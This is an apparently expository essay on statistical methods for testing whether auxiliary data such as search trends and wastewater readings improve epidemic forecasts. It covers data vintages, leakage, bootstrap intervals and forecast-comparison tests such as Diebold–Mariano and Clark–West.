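Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing COVID-19 Epidemic Forecasting Accuracy by Combining Real-time and Historical Data*, report large gains on both kinds of measure. They predicted daily confirmed cases in China in early 2020 from past cases, then added news articles, microblog posts and searches for "fever" on Baidu, China's main search engine. The table covers mainland China outside Hubei from 19 January to 29 February. Every model uses seven lags of past cases.

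| Data | RMSE | Correlation | Incremental correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases only | 152 | 0.852 | 0.006 |
| With searches | 139 | 0.905 | 0.168 |
| With news | 117 | 0.911 | 0.066 |
| With microblogs | 94 | 0.948 | 0.403 |
| With all three, one lag each | 90 | 0.954 | 0.167 |
| With all three, chosen lags | 87 | 0.960 | 0.435 |

Li and colleagues took "incremental correlation" from the influenza study, where it means the correlation between daily changes in the forecast and daily changes in cases. The term is easy to misread as the amount of correlation that the extra data added. The full model scored 0.435 and the baseline 0.006, a gain of 0.429. The influenza study used ordinary correlations, so those in the table are presumably not rank correlations.

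Microblogs alone cut the RMSE from 152 to 94, which was most of the improvement. The measures sometimes conflict on the rest. The version with one lag of each source has a slightly lower RMSE than microblogs alone but a much lower incremental correlation.

The size of the gains is doubtful. For each source, the researchers tried lags of 1 to 20 days and kept the setting with the lowest RMSE, apparently on the same six weeks they then used to compare the models. That setting for microblogs was 10 days outside Hubei but 1 day inside it, which may reflect noise more than any real difference in behaviour. The full model also seems to use 19 lagged values to predict 42 days.

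They also divided the days into ten groups at random and predicted each group from the other nine. A model predicting 10 February could therefore have trained on data from 9 and 11 February, although no agency forecasting at the time would have had the later data. This procedure tests how well a model fills gaps in a wave when most of the wave is in its training data.

Their significance tests have a related flaw. They repeated the procedure ten times, which gives 100 RMSE values per model, and the reported degrees of freedom (198) imply that they treated all the values as independent. But every value comes from the same few weeks of one wave, so more repeats would make the p-values smaller without adding information.

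In Hubei, extra data cut the RMSE from 658 to 325, while the correlation rose only from 0.963 to 0.990. The formula for efficient forecasts explains why such a small rise can accompany a halving of the error. It implies that the augmented model's RMSE divided by the baseline's is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r_{\text{aug}}^2}{1-r_{\text{base}}^2}}$$

This gives 0.52 for Hubei, where the actual ratio was 0.49, and 0.53 outside Hubei, where it was 0.57. A gain of 0.027 from a high baseline was therefore worth about as much as a gain of 0.108 from a lower one, so a correlation gain means little unless the baseline correlation is also reported.

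The incremental correlation in Hubei was already 0.958 without internet data, probably because of the jump on 12 February. Li and colleagues' main model includes a variable that equals 1 only on that day. If the baseline includes it too, both models can reproduce the jump, which then dominates the correlation. A model can't estimate the variable's effect when that day is held out, so these scores may come partly from fitted values instead of predictions.

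### Reading a gain by horizon

A chart of the gain at each horizon can mislead for the same reason. The table below uses invented correlations, and its last column applies the formula above. That formula is for Pearson's coefficient, but Spearman's is usually close to Pearson's when the data have no extreme values.

| Horizon | Baseline | Augmented | Gain | Implied change in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
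| 1 week | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −18% |
| 2 weeks | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | −10% |
| 3 weeks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 weeks | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.08 | +5% |

The extra data improve the one-week forecast by far more than they worsen the four-week forecast, but on a chart of gains the harm at four weeks would stand out and the benefit at one week would barely be visible. The average gain over the four horizons is about −0.01, which suggests the data are slightly harmful. However, a hospital planning next week's staffing would benefit from them, and the agency could leave them out of its four-week forecast.

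An average can also be identical for two opposite patterns. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The lead time and geographical variations of Baidu Search Index*, calculated rank correlations between searches and COVID-19 cases in China in early 2022, moving the searches back a day at a time. During Henan's spring outbreak, the correlation for the search term "novel coronavirus" rose from 0.40 on the same day to 0.69 eight days ahead, and peaked at 0.79 at eleven days. During Tianjin's winter outbreak, it fell from 0.89 on the same day to 0.14 eight days ahead. Averaged over zero to eight days, both come to 0.55. (These are correlations with the searches themselves and involve no baseline, so they aren't gains.)

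It is better to plot the two models' correlations side by side, with the loss difference at each horizon underneath. If a single summary number is needed, it should cover only the horizons the decision depends on.

### Putting an interval on the gain

The two correlations compared in a gain are calculated from the same outcomes and usually from similar forecasts. Calculating a separate interval for each correlation and checking whether the intervals overlap ignores this dependence.

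*Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, by Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues, shows how the correlation between two forecasts affects a test of whether one is better, using two sets of summer temperature forecasts over 17 years. In western Africa, the forecasts had correlations of 0.69 and 0.75 with the outcomes and 0.98 with each other. Testing the difference gave a p-value of 0.37 when the forecasts were treated as independent and 0.03 when the test allowed for their correlation. In central Europe, the correlations with the outcomes were 0.56 and 0.80, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.65, so the apparent gain of 0.24 was compatible with no improvement. Their simulations suggest that with 17 observations, a test would usually miss a real improvement of less than 0.2.

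These formulas assume normally distributed data and observations that are independent over time. Epidemic weeks are not independent, since a model that forecasts too low this week will probably do so again next week. A paired block bootstrap makes neither assumption. For one horizon, it works like this:

1. For each target week, put the outcome, the baseline forecast and the augmented forecast in one row.
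2. Draw a block of consecutive rows at random, put it back, and draw again until the new record is as long as the original.
3. Rank the new record afresh, calculate both rank correlations and subtract. Repeated weeks will tie, so use average ranks.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the gains is the interval.

Keeping the rows intact preserves the similarity between the forecasts, and drawing blocks preserves the runs of good and bad weeks. If there are several regions, each draw should include all of them for the chosen weeks, because the regions share the same waves. For a correlation of changes, the changes should be calculated before the blocks are drawn, because otherwise the joins between blocks will create changes that never happened.

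The blocks need to be long enough to contain most of the dependence between weeks. Yang, Santillana and Kou calculated intervals for ratios of squared error using blocks that averaged 52 weeks. Their full model, ARGO, selects individual search terms and uses a year of past influenza data. The autoregression with Google Flu Trends had 2.17 times ARGO's mean squared error, with an interval from 1.23 to 4.53. The interval is wide despite more than six years of weekly estimates because the record contains only about six blocks of that length. An interval calculated from a single wave would be unreliable because one wave can't show how much the gain varies between waves.

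*Correlation‐based tests of predictability* (Pincheira and Hardy, 2024) gives a formula-based test of whether two forecasts correlate equally well with the outcome. The test relies on a large-sample approximation, so it has the same difficulty with short records.

An agency should use the same draws for every horizon so that it can compute an interval for the difference between two horizons. Positive gains at all four horizons are weaker evidence than they look, because one lucky stretch of weeks can raise them all. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* describes a similar problem in weather forecasting, where noise can produce improvements that look systematic across forecast ranges.

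### Which decisions suit each measure

Rank correlation across places suits decisions about where to send a limited resource, but it isn't ideal because it counts every swap in the ranking equally. If an agency has ten testing units, confusing the 10th and 11th worst-hit states sends a unit to the wrong state, but confusing the 40th and 41st has no effect. A more direct score would be how many of the ten worst-hit states the forecast identified. Rank correlation over time is useful for screening many candidate series on different scales before building any models, or for a hospital that only wants to move elective surgery to a quieter week.

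Forecasts used to plan beds, staff and supplies should be judged by forecast error, because those decisions depend on how many patients arrive. If the hospital must also prepare for a bad week, the forecasts should be judged by the weighted interval score (WIS), because the upper end of the interval determines how much spare capacity to arrange. Forecast error also matters for a rule such as "open another ward above 200 admissions", because a forecast that is always double the actual number would trigger it far too often.

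The state agency should use WIS to decide whether to put wastewater data in its admissions forecast. Rank correlation is still worth calculating, because a disagreement between the two measures can help the agency choose what to try next. If adding wastewater data improves rank correlation but worsens WIS, the data may be improving the timing while the model gets the size or the intervals wrong. The agency can then rescale the forecasts using only earlier forecasts and outcomes, and score them again. It should also choose the deciding measure before running the test. Otherwise, if the measures conflict, as they do in Velichko and Mahmoud's results, it could pick whichever answer it preferred.

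## Whether the data would have been available in time

A comparison between two models also depends on which version of the data they receive. Health agencies and data companies keep correcting their figures for weeks after first publishing them. A researcher who downloads a series a year later gets finalised data, which include all the corrections, instead of the vintage data that a forecaster had on the day. A gain found with finalised data may not have existed on the forecast date, because the extra series may have been late, incomplete or wrong at the time.

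### One claims figure and one case count

McDonald and colleagues give an example from the region around Charlotte, North Carolina. They use insurance claims to plot the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, as it stood on several dates between 28 September and 19 October 2020. The series kept changing, with the largest changes to the most recent days.

Invented numbers show how a single value can change. Suppose the share for 24 September first comes out four days later, when only some of that day's claims have arrived:

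| Data as of | Visits for COVID-like symptoms | All visits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | 60 | 4,000 | 1.5% |
| 5 October | 150 | 7,500 | 2.0% |
| 12 October | 189 | 9,000 | 2.1% |
| 19 October | 220 | 10,000 | 2.2% |

In this example, the share rises because claims for COVID-like illness take longer to process than other claims. If a model adds 10 cases per 100,000 people for each percentage point of the share, its forecast on 28 September is 7 cases per 100,000 lower than with the final figure. A researcher who reruns the forecast with finalised data will miss this error.

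Testing a model on vintage data, the values as they stood on each forecast date, shows the effect of incomplete recent values but doesn't correct for it. On any such date, the older values in the training window are nearly complete but the newest is not, so the model learns from nearly complete values and then forecasts from an incomplete one.

The case counts for Charlotte, by contrast, stayed as first reported for three weeks, with a spike towards the end. On 19 October, a major correction removed the spike and changed all the earlier values. Spikes like this often appear when a health department clears a backlog. If it reports 700 old cases in one day, the seven-day average is 100 cases higher for a week. Johns Hopkins University, which compiled the counts, tried to move such cases back to the days they belonged to, but a forecaster working before the correction had only the uncorrected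 counts.

A fair replay uses vintage data for everything the models receive and finalised data for the outcomes, since the agency wants to predict what happened. This is possible only if somebody saved the old versions. McDonald and colleagues' research group had saved them in a public database, which can return any series as it stood on a past date. Economists have long tested forecasts this way, but epidemic forecasters often don't.

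### Delay, revision and changed definitions

The data that McDonald and colleagues used were late by different amounts and changed in different ways after publication.

| Series | Usual delay in 2020 | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 3 to 5 days | Large but fairly regular |
| Survey | 2 days | Rare |
| Google searches | At least a week | None expected |
| Reported cases | 1 day | Frequent and unpredictable |

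Delay is the easiest problem to reproduce. If a series arrives a week late, the researcher withholds the latest week of data from the model on every forecast date.

Revision is harder to reproduce because it changes values the forecaster already has. When revisions follow a regular pattern, as they do with claims, a forecaster can estimate the final value from the first one, which is a form of nowcasting. McDonald and colleagues did not try this, but they think it would probably have improved their claims models.

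Testing with finalised data can understate the value of an auxiliary series as well as exaggerate it, because the target series is revised too. If recent admissions are incomplete, the autoregressive baseline starts from a poor estimate of current admissions, which a wastewater series that is already complete can correct. Rerunning the forecasts with finalised admissions removes that advantage. Whether the value is understated or exaggerated depends on which series changed more.

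A change in definition can alter what a forecast means. Suppose a state counts every patient who tests positive on admission, then decides in March to count only those treated for COVID-19 and recalculates its figures back to January. A February forecast of 100 admissions might have been exactly right under the old definition, but the revised figure is 60. The researcher should score the forecast against figures that use the old definition, even though the finalised data use the new one.

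### The same test on vintage and finalised data

McDonald and colleagues repeated their comparison of models with and without extra data, using finalised data throughout instead of vintage data (the data available at the time of each forecast). Average scores were up to 10% better with finalised data, both for case forecasts and for hotspot prediction.

The 10% refers to the models' own scores, not to the gain from extra data. But it is large compared with that gain, which was only a few percentage points even for the best series. A researcher who compared an augmented model run on finalised data with a baseline run on vintage data could easily, and wrongly, attribute the whole difference to the extra series.

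The ranking of the series changed too. On finalised data, the Change Healthcare symptom series performed very similarly to the one from other providers, and both clearly beat the autoregressive baseline. On vintage data, the Change Healthcare series, which needed larger revisions, fell behind in case forecasting. An agency that tested only finalised data would have had no reason to prefer either series and might have paid for the worse one.

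McDonald and colleagues made an exception for Google searches, using finalised values with no delay. Google began publishing the series only in early September 2020, so no true vintage data existed for about the first three months of forecasts. They argue that Google had no reason to revise the values later and that a week's delay is not inherent to search data.

That is a reasonable way to estimate what search data could contribute if Google published them immediately, but it doesn't measure what an agency would have gained in 2020. Rerunning the models without the latest week of searches would show how much of the gain remains, particularly in rising periods, when a week's delay would probably hurt the forecasts most.

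### Less visible ways for later information to enter

A researcher can use vintage data and still let later information into the test, a mistake known as leakage. Smoothing is a common cause. A centred average replaces each value with the mean of that value and its neighbours on both sides. If wastewater readings for three successive weeks are 10, 10 and 40, the smoothed value for the second week is 20. The smoothed series appears to rise a week before the surge, but only because the second week's value includes the third week's reading, which was not yet available.

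Adiga and colleagues smoothed Virginia's wastewater data with a more elaborate filter of this type, which fits a curve to the readings around each week. They avoided using future readings by rerunning the filter whenever a new reading arrived, with a one-sided fit for the latest weeks. The smoothed values for those weeks change as more readings come in, so the series is revised even if the laboratory never corrects anything.

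They may also have used a little later information in some of their other choices. They apparently used the whole record to choose the filter's settings and the length of the training window. They also excluded sources with more than four missing values in a row, although an agency forecasting in 2021 could not have known which treatment plants would have gaps in 2023. None of these choices depended directly on forecast accuracy, so the effect is probably small. They filled gaps by carrying the last reading forward, which is safer than interpolating because interpolation uses a reading from after the gap.

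Leakage is more serious when researchers choose inputs by how well they perform on the period being scored. If a researcher tries 20 lags of a useless series and keeps the best one, that lag will probably look helpful by chance. Li and colleagues, who forecast China's first wave from internet data, apparently chose their lags this way. Choosing search terms this way carries the same risk, as does testing a series because it was known to have worked in that wave. Researchers can avoid the problem by making these choices on earlier data, or by repeating the selection on each forecast date using only what was available then.

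Future values of the auxiliary series can also enter the model directly. An ARIMAX model, which adds an outside series to ARIMA, needs wastewater values for the coming weeks to forecast admissions for those weeks. In a replay, the researcher has the real values for those weeks in the same file and can easily supply them by mistake. Adiga and colleagues avoided this by having their model forecast the wastewater values first.

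### Late wastewater data in Virginia

Adiga and colleagues simulated wastewater delays of one and two weeks by pairing each week's admissions with readings from one or two weeks earlier than before. They used their vector autoregression, the model that had given the best forecasts. The forecasts became less accurate but were still better than ARIMA's.

The model keeps the same form and the same number of coefficients throughout, and only the age of the wastewater data changes. The loss of accuracy with older readings is therefore evidence that fresh readings improve the forecast.

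Comparing the delayed models with ARIMA is less informative because they still differ in model type as well as in data. The comparison therefore can't confirm Adiga and colleagues' conclusion that wastewater data improves forecasts even when it arrives late.

Their significance test also needs checking. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions of scores, but their appendix describes its direction backwards. If they ran the test as described, a significant result would be evidence that the vector autoregression had higher, and therefore worse, scores. The average scores also favour the delayed models, so this may be only a slip in the description. The test also assumes that scores are independent, and those from neighbouring weeks are not.

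The simulation accounts for delays in the data but probably not for later revisions. The study's forecasts end in December 2023, but according to its references, the researchers accessed the data in March and May 2024. The models therefore probably received corrected values instead of those first reported.

### Forecasting from incomplete counts in Germany

Forecasters working in real time have to use data that will later be revised. Schienle describes the German forecasting hub for the 2024–25 season, in which eight models predicted general practitioner visits for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. The hub also covered confirmed influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), with one model for each. All of these series were revised after publication, so the forecasters had to estimate the final values for recent weeks before predicting future weeks.

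The simplest estimate scales up an incomplete count. If 80% of visits have usually been reported by a certain day, a count of 800 on that day suggests a final count of 1,000. This works as long as the reporting pattern holds. The hub's nowcasts were convincing overall, but some models' estimates were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. A plausible explanation is that doctors' offices closed and the models treated the real fall in visits as late reporting, so they scaled the counts up too much.

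An error of that kind carries over into the forecast. If a model estimates 1,000 visits for the current week when the true number is 850, even a perfect prediction of the growth rate will give a forecast about 18% too high.

The hub's experience affects how researchers should test extra data, although the hub itself was not such a test. The versions of a model with and without the extra data should start from the same nowcast of the target series. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the value of the extra data with the quality of the nowcast. If the extra data improves the nowcast, the researcher should score that benefit separately. An agency might find that wastewater data helps it estimate this week's admissions but does not improve its forecast for next month.

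### CDC's wastewater model

CDC built a model for state and national COVID-19 admissions that can run with or without wastewater data. The agency did not expect wastewater data to replace admissions data. In *Lessons from wastewater* (2023), CDC scientist Scott Olesen argued that a model forecasting admissions from wastewater alone "will not demonstrably outperform eyeballing" the admissions trend.

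CDC's *Model overview* explains how a later version of the model combines wastewater and hospital admissions data. The model estimates daily infections, which nobody observes directly, and uses them to predict both hospital admissions and the virus concentration at each treatment plant. It adjusts the infection estimates to fit both sets of data. Higher wastewater readings can therefore raise the infection estimates and the forecast before admissions rise.

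CDC runs the model without wastewater by setting the number of treatment plants to zero. The two versions are close to a matched pair, but they differ in more than their data. With wastewater, the model divides the state into the areas served by each plant and gives each area its own infection trend. It also lets the share of infected people who need hospital care change from week to week, while the admissions-only version holds that share constant. This second difference is probably minor, because the model's starting assumptions keep the changes to around 1% unless the data strongly support larger ones.

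CDC ran the model live from 5 February to 29 April 2024, according to *wastewater-informed-covid-forecasting*, its public description of the code. Most forecasts used wastewater data, but staff submitted the admissions-only version instead if a state had no recent wastewater data, if the readings looked unreliable or if the model failed to produce a stable fit. They recorded each decision and the reason for it.

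CDC generated the forecasts with and without wastewater data retrospectively, for 22 weekly dates from 16 October 2023 to 11 March 2024, using a version of the model that it had modified since the live run. Developers who have watched a winter unfold may improve a model in ways that suit that winter, even if they feed it only the data as they stood on each forecast date. Outsiders can't fully reproduce these forecasts because the wastewater data aren't public.

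CDC's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), last reviewed in February, before the final dates in that comparison, already states that wastewater makes COVID-19 forecasts "more accurate and robust". It illustrates this with a chart for one state, Massachusetts, from October to December 2022. CDC's web series on the model is more cautious, saying only that the data could help at critical times, such as the start of a surge. Neither the annual report nor the description of the code gives scores by state and week, so both are weak evidence about how large any gain was or where it occurred.

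### Running both versions live

The strongest design is to submit forecasts from both versions every week, as a team could do in CDC's influenza challenge. A live run keeps out later corrections and hindsight, and includes failures that a replay can miss. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2024) records that on 5 February 2024, the first date of its live run, CDC withheld Pennsylvania's forecasts and recent admissions because of a technical problem with the data. Three weeks later, CDC warned readers to treat the Texas data with caution for a similar reason. A researcher working from a finalised record might not see either problem.

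The agency should decide beforehand what to do when the wastewater data fail. If it scores only the weeks when both versions ran properly, it leaves out the weeks when wastewater was most likely to cause trouble. A fairer test would compare the whole procedure, including any switch to the admissions-only version, with the admissions-only version used everywhere. That comparison measures what the agency would gain in practice, including the benefit of staff checking the data.

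Even a well-run live pair can't show why one version did better. In CDC's model, an improvement could come from the wastewater readings or from the extra structure added with them. A third version with scrambled readings, like the placebo McDonald and colleagues used, would help separate the two. The agency would also have to keep the models unchanged during the season, or apply every change to all versions at once.

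The main drawback of live testing is its slowness. CDC's live run covered about 13 weekly forecast dates, all after the winter peak in admissions. A replay can cover several winters in a few days if somebody has saved the vintage data. An agency could use replays to choose a model and a live run to check that choice. It should start saving weekly copies of both series now, even if it doesn't plan to use the wastewater data soon.

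## What a gain inside one evaluation window can show

Testing on vintage data still leaves the agency to decide which weeks to score. Suppose it scores 100 weekly forecasts with and without wastewater data. In one stretch of 20 weeks, the wastewater data cut the error by 5 admissions on average, and in the other 80 weeks they increased it by 1. The average loss difference is

$$\frac{20 \times 5 + 80 \times (-1)}{100} = 0.2$$

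| Weeks averaged | Average loss difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +0.2 | Was it worth using the data every week? |
| The 20 good weeks | +5 | How much did the data help while they were helping? |
| The other 80 | −1 | What did it cost to use them the rest of the time? |

Using the data only in the 20 good weeks would have given an average gain of 1 admission over the whole record. But the agency found those weeks by looking at the results, so it first needs to know how easily such a stretch could occur by chance.

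### The Diebold–Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It divides the average loss difference, $\bar{d}$, by a measure of its uncertainty:

$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar{d}}{\hat{\sigma}}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = c_0 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{M-1}\frac{M-l}{M}\,c_l$$

Here $T$ is the number of forecasts, $c_0$ is the variance of the loss difference, and $c_l$ is the covariance between loss differences $l$ weeks apart. The tester chooses $M$, which limits how many weeks apart the compared loss differences can be. If weeks that favor one model tend to follow each other, the covariances are positive and $\hat{\sigma}$ grows. If two models are equally accurate and the record is long, $DM$ should fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

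The test works well for a steady gain but badly for the agency's record. Suppose the loss difference is 5 in every good week and −1 in every other week, with no noise. With $M = 4$ and the good weeks in the middle of the record, $\hat{\sigma}$ is about 4.6 and $DM$ is only 0.43. The formula treats the swing between 5 and −1 as noise, even though that swing is what the agency found.

This is a general problem. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu prove in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that when the expected loss difference changes over time, the variance estimate grows without limit as the record gets longer. If two models are equally accurate on average, a 5% test should wrongly report a difference one time in twenty, but with a long record this test almost never does. It can also miss real differences for the same reason. They fix this by measuring the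 variation around a local average that moves with time, which makes the test more reliable for the 0.2 but still gives no information about the 5.

Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives a real example from exchange rates. In monthly data on the pound and the dollar starting in 1973, a forecast of no change had a mean squared error of 0.0245, and a model based on interest rates had 0.0249. Standard tests find no significant difference. But the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s, then lost its advantage.

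### The fluctuation test

Rossi found the mid-1980s episode with the fluctuation test. Giacomini and Rossi (2008), in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, proposed it as a way to follow two models' relative accuracy through time. It works like this:

1. Calculate the loss difference for every forecast date.
2. Choose a window length of $k$ weeks before looking at the results. For a 100-week record, 30 weeks would be reasonable.
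3. Add up the loss differences in the first window and scale the sum, using the $\hat{\sigma}$ from the whole record:

$$F = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{k}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window}} d_t$$

4. Move the window forward a week and recalculate $F$, until the window reaches the end of the record.
5. Take the largest $F$, ignoring its sign, and compare it with a critical value.

Each $F$ is in effect a Diebold–Mariano statistic for one window. A 100-week record contains 71 windows of 30 weeks, and the largest of 71 statistics will often exceed 1.96 by chance. Giacomini and Rossi therefore worked out how large the maximum tends to be when the two models are equally good at every date. For windows covering 30% of the record, the maximum exceeds 3.012 only 5% of the time.

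In the agency's noiseless record, the best 30-week window contains the 20 good weeks and 10 others. Its loss differences add up to 90, so $F = 90/(4.6 \times \sqrt{30}) \approx 3.6$ and the test detects the episode. Random weekly noise with a standard deviation of only 3 admissions would typically lower $F$ to about 3.0, which is enough to hide the episode.

A large $F$ is evidence against equal accuracy at every date, but it doesn't show that the gain changed, because a steady gain could also produce it. To test for a change, the agency could apply standard tests for a shift in the average to the loss differences, as Martins and Perron (2015) suggest in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*. Giacomini and Rossi also offer a test for a single lasting reversal at an unknown date, which might suit a change such as the arrival of home testing.

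Rossi warns against using changes in a model's coefficients to judge whether its relative accuracy has changed. A coefficient can change without affecting relative accuracy, which can also change while the coefficients stay the same, for example because the outcomes have become more volatile. Although the wastewater coefficients grew during Virginia's surges, judging whether the wastewater data improved the forecasts then still requires comparing forecast errors in those surges.

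Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) point out in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* that the fluctuation test can fail to keep its false-alarm rate at the chosen level when the volatility of the loss difference changes. Epidemics tend to cause such changes, because errors in admissions forecasts usually grow with admissions. If the loss difference between two equally good models is typically 2 admissions in quiet weeks and 50 at a peak, one $\hat{\sigma}$ for the whole record is far too small for the peak. The largest $F$ will then tend to occur at the peak by chance, and the agency may conclude that wastewater helps (or hurts) in surges. Scoring the forecasts on a logarithmic scale should reduce this problem.

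### Very short episodes

The fluctuation test still averages over a sizeable part of the record, so it can miss an advantage that lasts only two or three weeks. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) show in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* that both tests can fail completely in this case, and that a larger advantage can be even harder to detect.

The reason is easy to see with one extreme week. Suppose 99 of 100 loss differences are zero and the other is an enormous number, $D$. The average is $D/100$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ is about $D/10$, so

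$$DM \approx \frac{10 \times D/100}{D/10} = 1$$

However large $D$ is, the statistic stays near 1 and never becomes significant.

Iacone and colleagues found the same effect in estimates of quarterly US GDP growth. They compared the median estimate from a survey of professional forecasters with a naive estimate of no growth. The last two columns of the table give the absolute value of each statistic.

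| Period | Survey's RMSE | Naive RMSE | Diebold–Mariano | Largest fluctuation statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | 0.37 | 1.66 | 7.27 | 5.83 |
| Same, plus three quarters of 2020 | 0.59 | 3.77 | 1.92 | 2.49 |
| Needed for significance | | | 2.03 | 3.01 |

Adding the COVID-19 quarters increased the survey's relative advantage, yet neither test then found it significant.

Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving such brief shocks out of the main comparison and examining them separately. If the tester knows when the shock happened, they can check whether that period's loss difference is unusual compared with those from ordinary periods. Otherwise, they can reserve the last part of the record and check whether it contains the largest squared loss difference. With 80 forecasts and no unusual events, the largest has a 5% chance (4 in 80) of falling in the last four.

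In their simulations, the best test depended on how long the difference in accuracy lasted. When one forecast became much less accurate for the last 20 of 80 dates, the fluctuation test detected the difference 88% of the time and the Diebold–Mariano test 55%. When the loss of accuracy was even larger but affected only the last date, the fluctuation test detected it 2% of the time, the Diebold–Mariano test 3%, and the test for a known date 67%.

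Leaving out short shocks is reasonable for judging ordinary performance, but a hospital cares most about the weeks when admissions jump. The agency should report those weeks separately instead of dropping them, but interpret them cautiously, because one extreme week might be a data error.

Shorter windows can also catch short episodes. Demetrescu and colleagues adapted the fluctuation test so that the window's share of the record shrinks as the record grows, with critical values designed for this. They found that professional forecasters outperformed statistical methods such as autoregressions mainly in recessions and did about equally well in calmer times.

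### Searching over start, length and horizon

It is hard to fix a window length when nobody knows how long the extra data helps for. A 100-week record with four horizons has 11,644 combinations of a horizon and an interval of 10 to 50 weeks, and anyone who searches them all will find some impressive gains.

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) develops a scan test that accounts for this whole search. The test starts by assuming that the candidate forecast is no better than the benchmark on any date at any horizon. For every permitted interval and horizon, it divides the sum of the loss differences by a number that depends mostly on the interval's length. The test statistic is the largest result.

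To find out how large the maximum could be by chance, Chen and colleagues take each interval's loss differences, subtract their average, multiply the results by random numbers centred on zero and run the entire search again. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is roughly the share of these random searches whose maximum exceeds the one in the real data. If the loss differences are correlated over time, the researchers also use similar random numbers for neighbouring months.

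The scan test differs from the fluctuation test in its starting assumption as well as in how widely it searches. The fluctuation test assumes equal accuracy, and rejecting that assumption doesn't by itself establish which forecast was better. Rejecting the assumption in Chen and colleagues' scan test is evidence that the candidate was better in at least one period. Running the scan test again with the forecasts swapped may also lead to a rejection, because each forecast can be better in a different period.

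Their application was UK inflation. One model used tens of thousands of individual price quotes each month, and the benchmark used only past inflation. The benchmark was more accurate at every horizon from 1 to 24 months before 2020, but the model with price quotes was more accurate at nearly every horizon afterward. The two differ in model type as well as in data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the quotes.

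Even when a scan test is valid, the interval with the largest statistic will usually overstate the true gain, because its statistic is the largest partly by luck. A significant interval may also contain only one event. Chen and colleagues, for example, have many months of data from after 2020, but they come from a single burst of inflation.

### Why 52 weeks can count as six

Loss differences from neighbouring weeks are rarely independent. Four-week forecasts made a week apart cover three of the same future weeks, so an unexpected surge in those weeks increases the error in both. The training data also change little from one week to the next, so a badly estimated coefficient causes similar errors for weeks. If a laboratory problem makes wastewater readings too high one week, they will probably be too high the next week as well.

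If the correlation between one week's loss difference and the next is $\rho$ and it fades steadily with distance, $n$ weeks contain about as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent weeks. With $\rho = 0.8$, a year of 52 weeks is worth 52 × 0.2 / 1.8, or about 6. Daily forecasts for the same year would add many more rows to the data file but little more information.

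This kind of correlation can produce long runs of apparent gain even when two models are equally good. If the loss differences are normally distributed, a run of weeks in which the same model does better lasts two weeks on average when the differences are independent, and almost five when $\rho = 0.8$. A three-year record would then contain about 30 runs, half of them in favour of the extra data, and a couple of those could easily last ten weeks or more. Someone who plots the record will see periods when the extra data seem to help and periods when they don't, and can probably think of an explanation for each.

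Ignoring the correlation also produces far too many false positives in significance tests. If two equally good models are compared over a single 13-week window chosen in advance, a test that treats the weeks as independent should find a significant difference 5% of the time. With $\rho = 0.8$, it finds one about 43% of the time. The Diebold–Mariano formula is meant to correct for this, but it relies on an estimate of the correlation from the same 13 weeks, so the correction is often too small.

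Adding regions helps less than one might expect. If every pair of regions has a correlation of $r$ between their loss differences, $m$ regions are worth about

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For 50 states, that is 4.6 when $r$ is 0.2 and only 1.2 when $r$ is 0.8. A national wave driven by one new variant could plausibly produce a high correlation, and its 50 state-level successes would then count as little more than one event. Regions are still useful for finding out whether a gain depends on one badly measured place.

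### The cost of estimating extra coefficients

Errors in estimating the wastewater coefficients add noise to the augmented model's forecasts, so the model is at a disadvantage against the autoregressive baseline even when the true coefficients are zero.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show how to allow for this when one model is a special case of the other. Write $\hat{y}_1$ and $e_1$ for the baseline's forecast and error, and $\hat{y}_2$ and $e_2$ for the augmented model's. They replace the ordinary difference in squared errors with

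$$f = e_1^2 - \left[e_2^2 - (\hat{y}_1-\hat{y}_2)^2\right]$$

The last term is the squared gap between the two forecasts. If the extra data are useless, this gap is pure noise, and its average is about the amount that noise adds to the augmented model's squared error. The test statistic is the average of $f$ over the forecasts divided by the standard error of that average, allowing for correlation over time. A value above 1.645 is significant at roughly the 5% level. The test is one-sided because the only question is whether the extra data help.

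Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra data were useless, so a test at the 10% level should have found a gain in 10% of cases. The ordinary test typically found one in less than 1% of cases, and the adjusted test in about 8%. According to *A novel approach to predictive accuracy testing in nested environments*, the adjusted statistic isn't guaranteed to follow a normal distribution, but it gives reasonably accurate results and has become standard in economics.

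Simplifying gives $f = 2e_1(\hat{y}_2-\hat{y}_1)$, which is positive whenever the extra data move the forecast in the right direction, even if they move it too far. Suppose the baseline predicts 100 admissions, the augmented model predicts 120 and 108 occur. The squared errors are 64 and 144, so the augmented model did worse. But $f$ is still positive, at $2 \times 8 \times 20 = 320$, because the wastewater data correctly raised the forecast.

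If that pattern is typical, the wastewater data are useful, but the model gives them too much weight. Moving 40% of the way from the baseline's forecast to the augmented model's would have given exactly 108. The agency could estimate a suitable percentage from earlier forecasts, or fit the coefficients on more data.

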